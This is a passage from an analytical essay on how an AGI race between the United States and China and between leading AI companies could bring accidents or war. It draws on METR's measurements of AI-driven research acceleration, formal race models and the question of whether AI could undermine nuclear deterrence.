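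Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, uses the atomic bomb to show how long it can take to turn a discovery into power. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945. Wu adds that rivals can work on the same discovery in the meantime, and that they need only enough power to resist the leader, which usually takes less time to build than enough to dominate. The example is an imperfect guide, because some of those years passed before the United States began a full-scale bomb project in 1942. But much of the later work went into building huge plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and better theory would not have removed the need for those plants.

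Military adoption adds further delay. Once a weapon exists, an army still has to test it, buy it in quantity, train people to use it and change its plans. Mueller assumes, because of such delays, that armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb AGI. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accepts in RAND's 2025 collection that slow procurement, caution and a strong preference for human control may hold armies back. But he expects competition to wear down this resistance, because a state would find it intolerable to be at the disadvantage that comes with staying much more cautious than its rivals.

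Slow diffusion can also mean that AI spreads to rivals before the leader gains much from it. Another RAND report, on when early leads in AGI become lasting economic dominance, describes two views. In the first, AGI is transformative but eventually spreads everywhere, as earlier technologies did. Rivals invest, imitate and shift resources until early advantages erode, and the main uncertainty is how long that takes. In the second, AGI differs from earlier technologies in ways that could let the leader pull away permanently. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took a strong version of the second view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that the United States could fall behind in hypersonic missiles or stealth and still keep the military balance, but that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage.

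The speed of diffusion matters to governments even if economists can reasonably treat it as a detail when convergence comes in the end. A government that fears coercion in three years would not be reassured by the prospect of convergence in fifteen. Copying may also be harder than it seems. Delaney points out that China has fewer advanced chips and might be unable to compete even with stolen American models.

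The case for slow diffusion is weaker for software, which doesn't have to be manufactured. The leader could therefore gain an advantage in cyberattack long before it has new weapons. Fearon's doubts about overcoming nuclear deterrence are relevant here, because this early advantage wouldn't decide the contest if software alone can't disarm a nuclear power.

Even where factories slow a military buildup, the delay doesn't guarantee peace. Because American shipbuilding was slow, Japan's planners in 1941 could reliably forecast their country's decline and had time to act on it. A production delay helps to keep the peace if the side that is behind can use it to catch up or protect itself. Otherwise, the delay mostly gives that side longer to consider attacking.

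### How fast is AI improving now?

The best evidence on the current pace of AI development comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had about 11 weeks of unusual access to Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team examined test results for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

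METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

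The doubling is uncertain. The newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Lorica reports that the estimate drops as low as 1.1 in some analyses of the benchmarks, and to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, and progress on those may be a poor guide to progress in the judgement that commanders need, or even in the vaguer parts of research.

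Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also tested four measures of progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Models that reason at length before answering showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times steeper than other models. The jump is weak evidence against Delaney's expectation of steady progress. Some forecasters underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

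Doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger change in the research itself. Cotra (2026) estimates how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, assuming they used to supply between half and two thirds of progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

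Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, output grows with the square root of labour, so the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for algorithms, which gives 4 to 9 for labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate of the current labour speed-up to about 10, which Cotra compares to researchers having ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

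Whether this is the start of a fast, moderate or slow takeoff depends on whether the acceleration feeds on itself. If progress now runs at twice its old pace and stays there, ten years' worth of progress at the old rate will take five years. If the pace doubles again every year, the same progress will take about 26 months, and if it doubles every six months, about 18 months. METR's measurement is consistent with all three. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation of compounding progress leads to superintelligence within a year. But the point about ideas getting harder to find also counts against compounding, because AI's contribution would have to keep growing just to hold the present pace. Before the assessment, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study from METR, described economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months, and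 reported significant disagreement about AI's research abilities.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI's contribution to research helps compress two years of normal progress into one. The company can meet it by observing such a doubling or by expecting one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces changes in the wording of the company's prospectus for its public share offering. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models "rather than on what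 we have observed from current models".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that the private version of Anthropic's risk report contained figures from which METR calculates a speed-up of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

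Anthropic recognised an acceleration only after the fact, even though it had access to its own training records, staff and unreleased models. A foreign intelligence service would have less to go on, so the one month that the test's first step allows for detection may be much too optimistic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, even in public models. But anyone in Beijing could have read about METR's findings in the press on the day they came out, and a government alarmed by news reports may not wait for its spies to confirm them.

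### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Two contributors to RAND's collection disagree about whether the world should want AI to advance quickly. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states know something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. They assume the worst, build up their own capabilities and may decide to strike before they fall behind. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Getting through this period faster and more openly could therefore make war less likely.

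Kreps also thinks AGI could be useful in a crisis. She imagines governments and companies running separate simulation systems with some shared rules. These systems could trace the effects of a blockade or estimate how an opponent would interpret a military exercise. If rivals' systems gave roughly similar forecasts, their leaders would be less likely to misread each other.

Brundage sees the pace itself as the problem. He argues that competition leads companies and governments to cut corners, and that this is already visible. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. Outside testers once had months to test some new models, but by 2025 they typically had days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of the change but doubts they explain all of it, because companies were still releasing models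 with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

He expects the same pressure to cause international crises. In a "flash war", automated systems on both sides would react to each other faster than people could follow, as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. A state might also attack because it feared that a rival's AI was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways to communicate, but they set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. Brundage thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

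Kreps and Brundage are partly talking about different periods. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so she sees the alternative to speed as decades of suspicion. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the long wait that worries Kreps will not happen. Her argument is also about reaching AGI sooner, so it has little bearing on how long the takeoff after AGI should last. The world could reach AGI in 2027 and take fifteen more years to reach superintelligence, or it could reach AGI much later and superintelligence soon after.

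Kreps and Brundage start from similar assumptions about transparency. Kreps assumes that governments will be able to follow progress through published test results, computing power and companies' disclosures. Brundage also expects moderate transparency, but he puts more weight on what outsiders would still miss. The collection's editors suggest that the dispute depends partly on whether competition makes openness less likely.

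METR's assessment offers some evidence on this. Anthropic let outsiders examine it, which is more than Kreps's argument requires. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Competition was thus a direct reason for secrecy, even at a company that had chosen to be examined. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the industry to slow down while METR's work was under way. Anthropic says in its safety policy that it can't commit to unilaterally following the stricter recommendations it makes for the industry. Both facts fit Brundage's account of companies that would prefer a safer pace but don't expect their competitors to keep to one.

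This evidence comes from one company in one country, and it doesn't show that greater speed has yet made any two governments more hostile to each other. Brundage's forecast for 2027 will soon be easy to check, and his claim about corner-cutting could be tested by tracking whether testing periods keep shrinking as models improve. Kreps's hopes are harder to test, because she would need to show that rival governments given the same forecasts come to agree about the risks, and that they keep publishing results once those results have military value. She acknowledges that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy for that reason.

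Even full transparency would help only with private information, not with the commitment problem. Kreps's case is therefore most convincing when rivals are closely matched but mistakenly think otherwise. If one really is about to pull away, transparency would show the other how little time it has left to attack before that happens.

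## Do more rivals make catastrophe more likely?

The bargaining examples so far involved only two states, but an AI race could have many more competitors. Extra competitors might cause more accidents, because each has to hurry, and more wars, because more governments would have something to fight about. The two risks can move in opposite directions, so it helps to consider them separately. Most formal models of AI races are about accidents.

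### The race to the precipice

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

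A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but when µ is small, a weaker team can often overtake a stronger one by skimping on safety.

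The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same s, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and if it does win, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ and the expected loss is ε/n. These are equal when

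s = µ/(en)

More teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win. A team in a field of five will probably lose whatever it does, so it expects to bear less of the danger it creates by cutting corners than a team in a field of two would, but it gains just as much by cutting them.

In the second case, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team with capability x chooses s = x/k, where k = en − e + 1, or complete safety if x is above k, so weaker teams take more risks. In the third case, each team knows every team's capability, and only the gap Δ between the best team and the second best matters. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is larger than e, so a leader with a close rival has to take risks to stay ahead.

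The probability of disaster in each case is:

- No information: 1 − µ/(en) if µ is below en, and otherwise zero.
- Private information: 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ is below k, and otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ).
- Public information: 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e. Otherwise, add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) to this.

The table applies these formulas to two teams and to five, with enmity at 0.5.

| Probability of disaster | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, five teams |
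|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Private information | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Public information | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

When cutting corners gives a large advantage (µ = 1), five teams are more dangerous than two in every row. When capability matters more (µ = 6), five teams are safer than two under private information, because the winner of a larger field is likely to be capable enough to win without cutting corners. With two teams, a team cuts corners only if its capability is below 1.5, and both are that weak one time in 16. With five, the threshold rises to 3, but all five fall below it only one time in 32. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 3.8, and at full enmity once it passes about 7.3.

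In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this no-information case, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it. The leading companies now test their own models constantly and can try each other's released ones, so they are probably closer to the public-information case, where adding teams always raises the risk. The paper's main recommendation about the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. But if a government merged them, the race between companies might become a race between states.

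This model doesn't include war. Its only catastrophe is an accident caused by the winner's carelessness, and a losing team can't sabotage the leader, threaten it or make a deal with it. The model also leaves out hatred so strong that a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, which would need e above 1. It assumes that a new team changes only the number of competitors, but a real newcomer might also publish safety research that the others could use, or hire away their staff.

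### Would fear of disaster slow the race?

Later models mostly keep to two players and ask whether a bad enough catastrophe would frighten them into slowing down. In work first released in December 2025, Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two states each decide when to deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each of them D. The state that deploys second gets a share S of the prize, which would probably be close to zero. The payoffs are:

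- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But deploying has a positive payoff only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because states in it deploy an AGI even though they expect to lose by it.

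For example, if I = 1, π = 0.5, S = 0 and D = 10, the suicide region runs from V = 2 to V = 12. At V = 7, leading is worth −2.5 and following is worth −5, so both states rush. If the disaster is twice as bad (D = 20), the region runs from V = 2 to V = 22.

This depends heavily on what a state expects to happen if it holds back. The follower's payoff is based on the assumption that the rival deploys immediately, with the same chance of disaster. If the rival would wait too, both could use the time for safety research and perhaps avoid the disaster. The model therefore fits a state that is already convinced its rival is about to deploy, a situation similar to that of Fearon's gunslingers. It is less useful for the years before that point.

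Tan notes that the disaster term would still cancel between any two players in a race with more than two, but leaves the full analysis of larger races for later work. The cancellation alone doesn't make a larger race more dangerous than a two-state race. But the gap between each state's interest and the collective interest grows with the number of states, because a planner acting for all of them would count D once for each. In the example, two states together should want to wait until V reaches 22, and by the same reasoning five should wait until it reaches 52, although each state alone would still rush at 2.

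The model also covers states that trust their own engineers more than their rivals'. Suppose a state thinks that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.5 and its rival's with probability 0.4. By deploying first, it expects to reduce the chance of disaster by 0.1. If disaster counts as a loss of 10, this reduces the expected loss by 1, which is enough to offset the cost of deployment, so the state would go ahead even if AGI had no other value. Tan links this to the "unilateralist's curse", in which several actors can each take a risky step alone, so the one that most underestimates the risk decides for everyone. This danger grows with the number of actors. If each has an independent 10% chance of underestimating the risk enough to act, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two actors and 41% with five.

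### When restraint can hold

A RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), is more hopeful, because the two countries in its model choose their strategies before either is committed to racing. Each picks a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

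Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates whatever the other does and both end up worse off than if neither had. If it is less than c, neither gains by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual acceleration is also stable, so the countries have to coordinate on the better of the two outcomes. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, for example, the threshold is c = 2.

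The report also includes a repeated version of the game, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. Suppose c = 1, which makes the single game a prisoner's dilemma, and joint caution earns a country 0.25 more than accelerating alone in each round without AGI. Restraint is then stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below 20%. An agreement could therefore work for years and fail just before AGI, when it matters most.

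The single game can be extended to more countries. Suppose that c = 3, and that a country that accelerates is three times as likely to win as each country that doesn't, as in the example. A country with one rival should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 67% likely to hold back too. With four rivals that decide independently, it needs to be about 86% sure of each one. The temptation to accelerate alone drops only slightly, from 2 to about 1.8, but one country that accelerates is enough to impose the cost on everyone, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

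In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-maximising companies that can each adjust their speed of AI development over time, anywhere from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. There is no danger as long as the more capable AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any moment, and the risk may rise as the AI gets further ahead of safety research. A company's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

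The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how risky racing is:

- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing (keeping the frontier in step with safety research) is.
- In between, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth each company gets if both speed up, minus what it loses from its rival's progress. If the hazard is below this limit, companies gain from racing even when both do it. The upper limit is what a company gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. With the values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations (α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5), the limits are 0.5 and 1. Unlike in the suicide region, a greater danger helps here, because a company that slows down can reduce the risk it faces.

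Secrecy makes pacing harder. A company that races in secret for a time L before its rival notices gains a lead of L(1 − g), and in the middle range this can make cheating worthwhile unless L is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay. Companies that interact repeatedly can deter cheating by threatening to race in response, but the threat only works if they can see the cheating. Armstrong and colleagues found earlier that information is dangerous, but in their model teams chose their safety level once, so news of a close rival could only make them more reckless.

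Having more than two companies might help or hurt. Each would gain less from a general speed-up because more rivals would also be speeding up, so joint restraint should be more attractive. But there would also be more secret projects to find.

The model that most resembles war is in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), where the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would give them the most economic growth, but in the basic game, a prisoner's dilemma, both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable, even repeated play, which usually helps players cooperate. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the game includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse, misaligned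 AI or the spread of AGI to others. The two powers might then cooperate on nonproliferation, which suggests that two rivals may find it easiest to agree on preventing new rivals from emerging.

### From accidents to war

The table below uses invented numbers to compare worlds with two, three and five leading powers. It assumes that each pair of powers has an independent 2% chance of going to war in a given year. Capabilities are random, as in the precipice model, and a power counts as far ahead if its lead over the second is more than half the range of possible capabilities. If one laggard stops a power that is far ahead, all the laggards are assumed to gain equally, but the one that acted loses half of its gain in doing so.

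| | Two powers | Three powers | Five powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that could fight | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one war in a year | 2% | 5.9% | 18.3% |
| Chance that one power is far ahead | 25% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| Chance that some laggard tries to stop it | 100% | 75% | 60% |

The first two rows give the basic argument that more rivals make war more likely. A group of n powers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of powers. Five powers form ten pairs, so for them to be as peaceful as two powers, the average pair would have to be about ten times less likely to fight.

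Many pairs of states have no quarrel. If five powers formed one bloc of three and another of two, only six of the ten pairs would be hostile. The risks of war between those six pairs also aren't independent, since a war between any two opposing members could drag in both blocs. During the Cold War, political scientists disagreed about whether having more great powers made war more likely. Kenneth Waltz thought a world of two superpowers was safer than one of several, because each superpower knew its main opponent and neither depended much on its allies. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer thought the opposite, partly because a state that has to watch several others can give less attention to a quarrel with any one of them.

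A monopoly has no pairs of leading powers to fight each other, but Burdette and Demelash warn that the monopolist might still attack a challenger. A single leader would have less reason to skimp on safety, so monopoly looks best in the accident models. Its effect on the risk of war depends on how the leader gained its monopoly and whether a rival is about to catch up.

#### Three powers and their alliances

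Two rivals can be equally strong, but three cannot each match the other two combined. If A is at least as strong as B and C together, and B is at least as strong as A and C together, then C must have no strength. Suppose three states have a million advanced chips each, so each faces rivals with two million between them. If A buys another million to match its rivals, B faces three million. No distribution of chips would satisfy all three, so if they all insist on this standard, at least one will always see a reason to build more.

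The problem applies to assets whose value is relative, such as computing power for AI research, and much less to nuclear retaliation. A state needs only enough surviving warheads to make an attack unbearable, even if its enemies together have more.

Alliances can make a lagging state safer. Two laggards that pool their chips and researchers might keep up with a leader that neither could match alone, which would leave neither with much reason to attack preventively. But an alliance can also shift power faster than technology does. If three powers are equal and the odds in a war follow relative strength, each has an even chance against either of the others but a one-in-three chance against both together. In the earlier bargaining model, with war costing 0.2 of the good per round, a drop of about 0.08 in its chance of winning in one round was enough to make an evenly matched state attack. An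 alliance between two of the three powers would lower the third's chance by 0.17, and could do so as soon as they signed a treaty.

AI could make such a shift quicker, because an ally can copy a finished model in hours, while it took years for one state to give another a nuclear arsenal. But allies also fall out, and a government that expects the alliance against it to break up has a reason to wait, which the simple model leaves out.

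#### Who did it, and who will pay?

If there are only two leading powers and one has its data centres sabotaged, it can be fairly sure who was responsible. If there are five, it has four suspects. Suppose its investigators suspect all four equally, then find a clue pointing to one of them. If such a clue is three times as likely to point to the real culprit as to any particular innocent state, they would still be only 50% sure. Some governments would not retaliate on that evidence, so saboteurs would have less to fear. Others would retaliate and might hit the wrong country. A third state could plant the clue to start a war between its rivals.

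More rivals also mean more states that could stop a leader, but each would prefer that another took the risk. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, and it is the basis for the last row of the table. A lone laggard acts whenever it expects to gain more than it loses. If two laggards behave alike, each acts half the time, and nobody acts a quarter of the time. With four, each acts about 21% of the time, and nobody acts about 40% of the time.

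Under MAIM, the deterrence scheme of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), each of several rivals may leave it to the others to sabotage the leader. This free-riding makes an attack on the leader less likely but a decisive lead more likely, so whether it is good or bad depends on which of those outcomes is worse.

#### Safety in near-equals

However, there is a good argument for preferring more rivals. If several powers are nearly equal, perhaps none of them can gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would remove the main motive for preventive war. In the third row of the table, one power is far ahead a quarter of the time when there are two powers, but only about 3% of the time when there are five.

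Wu gives some reasons to expect this to hold in practice. Dominance depends on how far ahead the leader is, not on how capable it is. A leader can run into a bottleneck while the others catch up, and it can't disable competitors it doesn't know about. Even if it can break into a rival's systems, it needs time to turn that access into control, and the rival will be looking for ways to resist. Wu writes mainly about competing AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to states.

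The argument is weaker in a fast takeoff. If the second-placed power is two months behind and capability doubles every year, the leader is about 12% more capable. If capability doubles every month, the same gap makes the leader four times as capable. States that look nearly equal before a takeoff might not stay that way once it starts, so having more rivals protects against domination mainly when progress is slow enough for those behind to stay close to the leader.

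Close competition also makes accidents more likely in the precipice model, because a leader with a narrow lead skimps on safety when everyone's capability is public. The average lead shrinks as teams are added, from a third of the range of possible capability with two teams to a sixth with five. More rivals may therefore raise the risk of an accident while making it less likely that one of them conquers the others.

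### Eight futures from RAND

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, address the question with scenarios instead of equations. They reviewed earlier work, conducted 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts, and wrote eight scenarios that differ in how centralised AGI development is and who benefits.

| Result | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
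|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Mushroom Cloud Computing, the scenario built around war, is one of those with a single leader. China sees the United States pulling ahead, fears economic strangulation and permanent inferiority, and takes radical action, perhaps against Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues, like Mueller, compare this to Japan's position in 1941, though they note that China is deeply integrated with the global economy. The scenario also assumes that controlling a few key points in the supply chain would be enough to stop the other side's AI programme. If it were not, AGI would probably spread to many actors, which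 they think "would probably avoid" such a war while creating other tensions.

Some of the scenarios with several actors are dangerous, though. In Cold War 2, China and the United States reach rough parity, and the danger comes from miscalculation involving autonomous drones, ships and submarines around Taiwan and the South China Sea. In the Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap, so states, companies, criminals and political radicals all have it, and governments exhaust themselves dealing with cyberattacks and malfunctioning AI systems. The coalition scenario goes well partly because AI helps defenders as much as attackers and because the allies keep cooperating to restrict chip exports.

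The number of leaders does little by itself to determine whether war breaks out. Two scenarios, The New '90s and Mushroom Cloud Computing, both begin with an American lead. In the first, rivals fall more than a year behind and become too weak to challenge the United States. In the second, China decides to act while it still can. The scenarios differ in whether the laggard believes it has both a reason and an opportunity to fight.

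Pavel and colleagues' Corked Bottle scenario also conflicts with Tan's suicide region. In the scenario, an AI accident frightens governments into a treaty and the race slows considerably, although both powers keep developing AGI in secret. Tan expects a limited disaster to change little, because the winner would still take everything.

Pavel and colleagues chose the scenarios for the size of their consequences, not as forecasts, and say that some may be unlikely. The scenarios therefore aren't evidence that war is more probable under a single leader, although war's appearance there does fit the theory of preventive war.

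### The count in late 2026

Only two states are real rivals, the United States and China. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the contest as between these two. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, and no third country has a company close to either.

There are more rivals if we count companies. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public models. The United States has five if we include Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX), which are further back. Several Chinese companies are also in the race.

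The number of teams makes a large difference in the precipice model. With public information, µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 42% for two teams, 53% for three and 67% for five. These figures are not estimates of the real risk, but they show that the relevant count for accidents is the number of companies. Enmity can also be changed. Fudenberg and Koh point out that when Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. An agreement among American companies would still leave out Chinese companies.

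For assessing the risk of war, the number of states is more useful than the number of companies, because companies don't have armies. Only two states, the United States and China, now lead in AI, which avoids the three-power problem and most of the difficulty of working out who carried out an attack. It also means China would have no one to help it stop an American bid for dominance. Russia has no company near the frontier, but it would still matter in a war because of its large nuclear arsenal, and it would have reason to worry if a rival's AI threatened to make that arsenal useless.

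Both counts could change. A lag of a few months may mean rough parity today, but in a fast takeoff it could leave the United States with a monopoly. The counts could also grow quickly. Pavel and colleagues note that models are software that people can easily upload and download, so a theft or deliberate release could create new competitors. Running AGI at scale would still take a great many chips, and export controls on chips are one of the few ways a government can influence how many rivals it has.

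## Could AI undo nuclear deterrence, and would the fear of it be enough to start a war?

In his essay for RAND's collection on the AGI race, Fearon concludes that even if AGI made its owner vastly richer, the owner still couldn't conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Before 1945, an army had to beat the enemy's army before it could threaten the enemy's cities, so a state's safety depended on its size and wealth. Nuclear missiles let a state threaten those cities without defeating the army first. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, but which the United States can't safely invade because it could answer with nuclear weapons.

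He compares the older kind of war to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

A lagging state has this protection only while its weapons could survive a first strike. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out two conditions for superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It would have to increase military power suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere with it, and it would have to undermine rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. They don't claim that either will happen. They take both assumptions from people who want the United States to race, and argue that anyone who believes them should also expect the race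 to risk a war.

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that whether deterrence survives matters more than who wins the AI race. If it survives, the winner won't rule the world, though it might win many smaller wars. Nuclear threats are credible only when a state's vital interests are at stake, which is why American weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. An AGI power could therefore start conflicts in third countries without making nuclear war much more likely. If deterrence fails, Goldstein and Salib think everyone is in danger whoever wins, because threatened states will take desperate steps to keep their ability to retaliate. They are unsure whether deterrence will survive.

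To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all its weapons before they could launch, and shoot down the rest. Silos and bomber bases don't move, so the attacker already knows where to aim. It would be harder to find and destroy submarines and mobile launchers, disable command networks, and intercept the missiles that were launched.

### Submarines

A missile submarine can stay underwater for months and may carry as many as 200 warheads. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), the two guests, both of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explain why such submarines are so hard to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen. Only low-frequency sound travels far, but the ocean distorts it and growing ship traffic drowns it out. Modern submarines are so quiet that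 they sometimes collide with each other.

During the Cold War, the United States tracked Soviet submarines by detecting them with seabed microphones as they passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, then following them with attack submarines. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s said his staff could "do a body count" of the Soviet missile submarines. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an online analysis from 2026, quotes this remark but concludes that no country can now find all of another's submarines.

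AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. Satellites can look for a submarine's surface wake, magnetic detectors can sense its hull, and underwater drones can follow it. Each method has physical limits. A magnetic signal falls with the cube of distance, so it is eight times weaker at twice the range. Cloud and ice block satellite lasers.

The defender can also make its submarines harder to find by running them deeper and slower, jamming sensors, or playing recorded submarine noise through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could hunt them.

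*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* nevertheless estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI could build a useful tracking system in two to four years, because much of the work is software. New submarines designed to evade it would take five to seven years, even with AI doing most of the design. This comparison somewhat understates how quickly the defender could respond, since it could use decoys and new patrol routes much sooner.

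### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry long-range missiles on large trucks. These are easier to find than submarines, and commercial radar satellites can already photograph moving vehicles of that size. The bottleneck is analysis, because the United States collects more images than its analysts can study. AI is good at picking out a familiar shape from a huge set of images, and it can be trained on pictures of the launchers that China drives through Beijing in parades.

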